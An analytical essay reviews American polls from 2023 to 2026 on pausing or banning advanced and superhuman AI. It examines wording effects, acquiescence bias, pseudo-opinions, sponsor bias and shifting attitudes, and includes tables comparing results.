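Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people are more willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it, although the two amount to the same policy. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable sample said it should forbid them. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, traced the gap to people without a strong view. Forbidding and allowing both sound like taking action, which these people would rather avoid, so they say no to both questions.

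The wording of a proposal could matter for AI because many people have had no strong view on the subject. In a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research center then at Oxford University, 31% of Americans supported developing machines that could outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, and 27% opposed it, according to AI Impacts. About four in ten took neither side.

"Ban" is close to "forbid." FLI's answers, as the institute reports them, are closer to "not allow," because they describe when superhuman AI should be developed without mentioning a law against it. Rugg's result suggests that FLI's respondents would have been less willing to endorse a legal ban, and a drop of 16 points, like the one he found, would have taken FLI's 64% down to 48%. But AIMS used the word "ban" and still found 63% support, so the word can't deter many people. It also can't explain why AIMS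 and Public First got such different results, because both asked about bans.

### Length without a controlled test

None of these polls isolates the effect of a halt's length. Each pollster took the length from the proposal it was testing, so other things changed along with it. The questions about a six-month pause followed the pause letter and covered "some kinds of AI development," while the questions about a halt until AI is safe came two years later and covered far more powerful systems. A longer halt might reduce support while a more alarming technology increases it, and the two effects could cancel out.

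FLI gave all 2,000 respondents the same list of answers, which shows how many people prefer "never" to "not until it is safe" but not how many would accept each. It could have tested whether support falls for a ban by asking a random half about a six-month pause on superhuman AI and the other half about a permanent ban. The margin of error on the difference would have been about four points.

The table runs from the broadest target to the narrowest and, within each target, from the shortest halt to the longest.

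| What would stop | For how long | Poll | Format | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research into AI | No end stated | Public First, March 2023 | Rating item | 24% |
| Some kinds of AI development | Six months | YouGov, April–August 2023 | Rating item | 56–69% |
| Advanced AI | Until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Rating item | 64% |
| Expert-level AI | Until shown to be safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Forced choice | 40% |
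| Expert-level AI | Forever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Forced choice | 17% |
| AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | Until stronger regulations exist | Verasight, 2025 | Rating item | 67% |
| AI smarter than humans | No end stated | Sentience Institute, 2023 | Rating item | 63% of those with an opinion |
| Superhuman AI | Until shown to be safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Forced choice | 34% |
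| Superhuman AI | Forever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Forced choice | 30% |

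## How firm are these opinions?

Americans consistently lean toward caution about AI, but their support for any particular halt isn't firm. In 2023 few of them worried about AI day to day, and many who backed a pause had probably never considered one before a pollster asked. By 2026 they had become warier of AI, but the evidence that more of them wanted to stop it is much weaker.

### Agreeing with both sides

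In its 2023 AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute tested for acquiescence bias with a pair of opposite statements. Anthis and colleagues report that 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows down AI, while 36.7% agreed that they opposed it. These add up to 107.7%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 7.7% agreed with both. Some of them may have missed the word "oppose."

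Averaging the two versions gives a fairer estimate. Disagreeing with "I oppose" amounts to support, so support is 63.3% on the reversed statement, and the average of that and 71.0% is about 67%. This treats 7.7% of respondents as people who would agree with either statement, and assumes that their real views are evenly split. It also assumes that the same people had an opinion on both statements, because both percentages exclude anyone who chose "no opinion."

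On those assumptions, acquiescence added about four points. The AIMS questions about bans used the same format, so a similar correction would lower support for banning smarter-than-human AI from 63% to about 59%. On the pause questions, people said whether they supported or opposed a proposal, a format that encourages agreement less.

### Opinions made up on the spot

People will also give opinions on things they have never heard of. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues described asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975 should be repealed. There was no such law, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had one.

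These answers can still reflect general attitudes. Someone who distrusts Washington might favor repealing an unfamiliar federal law on principle. Similarly, someone who had never heard of a training pause could react to the phrases "technology leaders" and "profound risks." That answer would express a real wariness of new technology, but not a considered view on whether six months is the right length. A different description of the policy might easily change it. Elsey and Moss warned that the topic of their own poll was probably new to most respondents and that some answers could be pseudo-opinions.

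Another survey from April 2023 suggests that support was soft. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, asked 300 people on Prolific whether labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Only 24% said yes, 37% said maybe and 39% said no. Elsey and Moss found 51% support and 25% opposition on the same website that month. The "maybe" option probably attracted many mild supporters, but it can't explain why opposition was also higher. The Observatory's question described a more specific proposal, and the Observatory didn't adjust its small sample to match the population.

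People who invent an answer presumably tend to pick a mild one, so strong answers are a better guide to settled opinion. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, as listed by AI Impacts, 30% strongly supported a six-month pause and 7% strongly opposed it. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by about four to one but were well short of a majority.

### How much people cared

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. They estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. Forty-eight percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse. The respondents came from Prolific, whose users tend to see AI as less of a threat than other panels do, so the public may have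 been somewhat more worried.

Monmouth University had found much more pessimism that January, with just 9% expecting more good than harm. Its poll had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," and Elsey and Moss offered more gradations of good and harm. If such differences in wording and answer options can move a figure from 9% to 48%, many people can't have had a settled view.

Question format also affects how important AI appears. In AIMS, 72.4% agreed that AI safety was "one of the most important issues in the world today." But when Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% named AI, according to AI Impacts. Respondents can agree that many issues are important, but they have to leave out the rest when naming only one.

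By 2026 AI was far more familiar. In June the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48% of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard a lot about it, compared with 36% for health care costs. A month earlier, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 40% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. Both pollsters raised the subject themselves, so the results don't show how AI would rank if voters named their own priorities.

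Two surveys by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) provide better evidence that opinions were hardening, because they asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, while the share giving no answer fell from 15% to 9%. The share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share giving no answer also fell.

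### Do news and knowledge change the answers?

After asking its first questions, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each respondent a news item about the dangers of AI, then asked again. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a *Time* article calling for AI to be shut down. Support for a pause by the labs rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government moratorium if the labs didn't act rose from 22% to 35%.

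A 15-point jump after one news item suggests that many people were open to persuasion. But the experiment had no control group, and respondents could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. They also answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. None of the items made the case against a pause. With about 50 people per survey, the differences between news outlets mean little, though support for a lab pause fell in one of the Fox News groups.

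Opinions differed with how much people already knew. On Bryson Gillette's knowledge test for the Future of Life Institute, 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI stopped or held back, compared with 49% of low scorers, a gap far larger than chance would produce.

Teaching people about AI would not necessarily make them want to halt it. High scorers were also older and better educated, and 47% were 55 or over. Low scorers found the arguments on both sides less persuasive. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI for 68% of low scorers and 91% of high scorers, while possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI for 48% and 79%. Among low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was their second most popular approach. They seem to have had weaker opinions or answered less carefully, rather than being enthusiastic about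 AI.

### What if caution has a cost?

Most poll questions about a pause don't mention that it might delay medical treatments or let China catch up. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has respondents consider such drawbacks. In its surveys, people read a briefing and the best arguments from each side, which experts on both sides have reviewed. For its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered several rules for AI, including a government test for programs that make decisions about things like hiring and health care.

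Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against these regulations convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, so at least 36% must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Even so, 79% favored the government test, compared with 81% in 2024. The survey also found that support for a treaty banning the development of weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control fell from 81% to 74%. People seem able to accept that regulation has drawbacks and still want it, but a test before release requires much less of companies than a halt.

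Gallup described the trade-off more briefly. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults in 2025 wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Since 79% also considered an American lead in AI important, at least 59% held both views. They may have seen no conflict, because a country can keep its safety rules and still be ahead.

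Mentioning China doesn't seem to change the balance of opinion much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

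However, "careful" development could mean almost anything. The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closer to measuring support for a halt. In it, 59% of adults thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but 64% wanted it banned or held back, so at least 23% held both views. Similarly, at least 40% wanted to stop or delay expert-level AI even though they thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would still support a pause if China carried on, or if it meant waiting five more years for a cancer drug.

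### Do campaigning sponsors get higher figures?

If sponsors with a cause were inflating support, they should get higher figures than other pollsters on similar questions. The table compares four pairs of polls, one from each kind of sponsor, with opposition or the rival answer in brackets where both polls reported it. AI Impacts lists all the 2023 results and warns that Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, may have an agenda.

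| Question | Sponsor with a possible agenda | Other pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, no arguments given, 2023 | AI Policy Institute: 49% (25%) | YouGov: 56% (20%) |
| Pause until a condition is met, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: 64% | Verasight: 67% |
| Careful or fast development | AI Policy Institute, 2023: 82% (8%) | Fox News, 2025: about 80% (20%) |
| Slowing AI or leaving it alone, 2023 | Data for Progress: 56% (35%) | Ipsos: 75% (21%) |

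The campaigning sponsor has the lower figure in three of the four pairs and about the same figure in the fourth. The first pair is especially useful because YouGov did the fieldwork for both polls. None of the questions match exactly. The AI Policy Institute asked about a legally enforced pause, while Ipsos asked whether unchecked development or regulation that slowed AI down was the bigger risk. These differences could hide a modest sponsor effect, but a large one is unlikely. The Existential Risk Observatory, which also campaigns, recorded the lowest support of all for a pause.

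Sponsors have more influence over which results readers hear about. When the AI Policy Institute launched, it highlighted the 72% who supported slowing AI down rather than the 49% who supported a legally enforced pause.

### Faster than people want

In 2026, Americans were more likely than in 2023 to think AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a YouGov poll (2026) and AP-NORC all put the share above 60%. The last column of the table leaves out people who were unsure.

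| Fieldwork | Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | 49% | 30% | 3% | 60% |
| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| September 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The rise from 2023 is probably real, even though different pollsters asked the questions. AIMS respondents tended to give more worried answers than YouGov's, so the AIMS figure for 2023 is more likely to be too high than too low. Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels by random sampling, which removes one of the main doubts about the earlier polls. Almost nobody is undecided in the AP-NORC results, so people who would have said "not sure" elsewhere probably had to choose an answer, which may be why AP-NORC's last figure is lower.

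Small changes between polls are less trustworthy. In mid-May 2026, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% from an earlier YouGov poll, but the result a few weeks after that poll was 65%. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

Some alarming new figures don't belong in this trend because their questions differ from earlier ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival that September, whereas YouGov had found 46% concerned in April 2023 that AI might end the human race. A "potential threat" is milder than the end of humanity, so we can't tell how much of the 27-point difference reflects a change in opinion.

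### Prohibition in the 2026 polls

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters on the demand in its superintelligence statement, using almost the same wording. According to the toplines, *AI Principles* (2026), 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure.

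Support was five points higher than the 64% who chose a ban or a halt in the institute's 2025 survey, but that isn't good evidence that support rose. The new question asked likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and people's tendency to agree with statements could by itself account for most of the difference. Respondents had also just read six pairs of arguments about AI, none of them about prohibiting superintelligence. The reported margin of error, 4.7 points, implies that the weighted sample was only about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

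In the same poll, prohibition had less support than four other safeguards, such as requiring an off-switch for powerful AI. Between 76% and 85% of respondents agreed with those safeguards, and fewer were unsure about them than about prohibition.

When Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in late September, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). That is nearly twice the 30% who had chosen "never" in 2025. It isn't a fall from 64%, because the new question offered no option to wait until the technology was safe. Unless opinion had changed dramatically, most people who choose a conditional halt must also say they are opposed when the question doesn't mention the condition.

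That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with majority opposition to superintelligence, because CBS asked about AI development in general, which includes products people already use.

Party politics could still change these opinions. Elsey and Moss found no clear party difference over a pause in 2023, and in YouGov's poll of May and June 2026, majorities of both Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) thought AI was advancing too quickly. But by September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. President Trump has cited China in arguing against slowing AI down, and Republicans who have never thought much about a pause may adopt his view.
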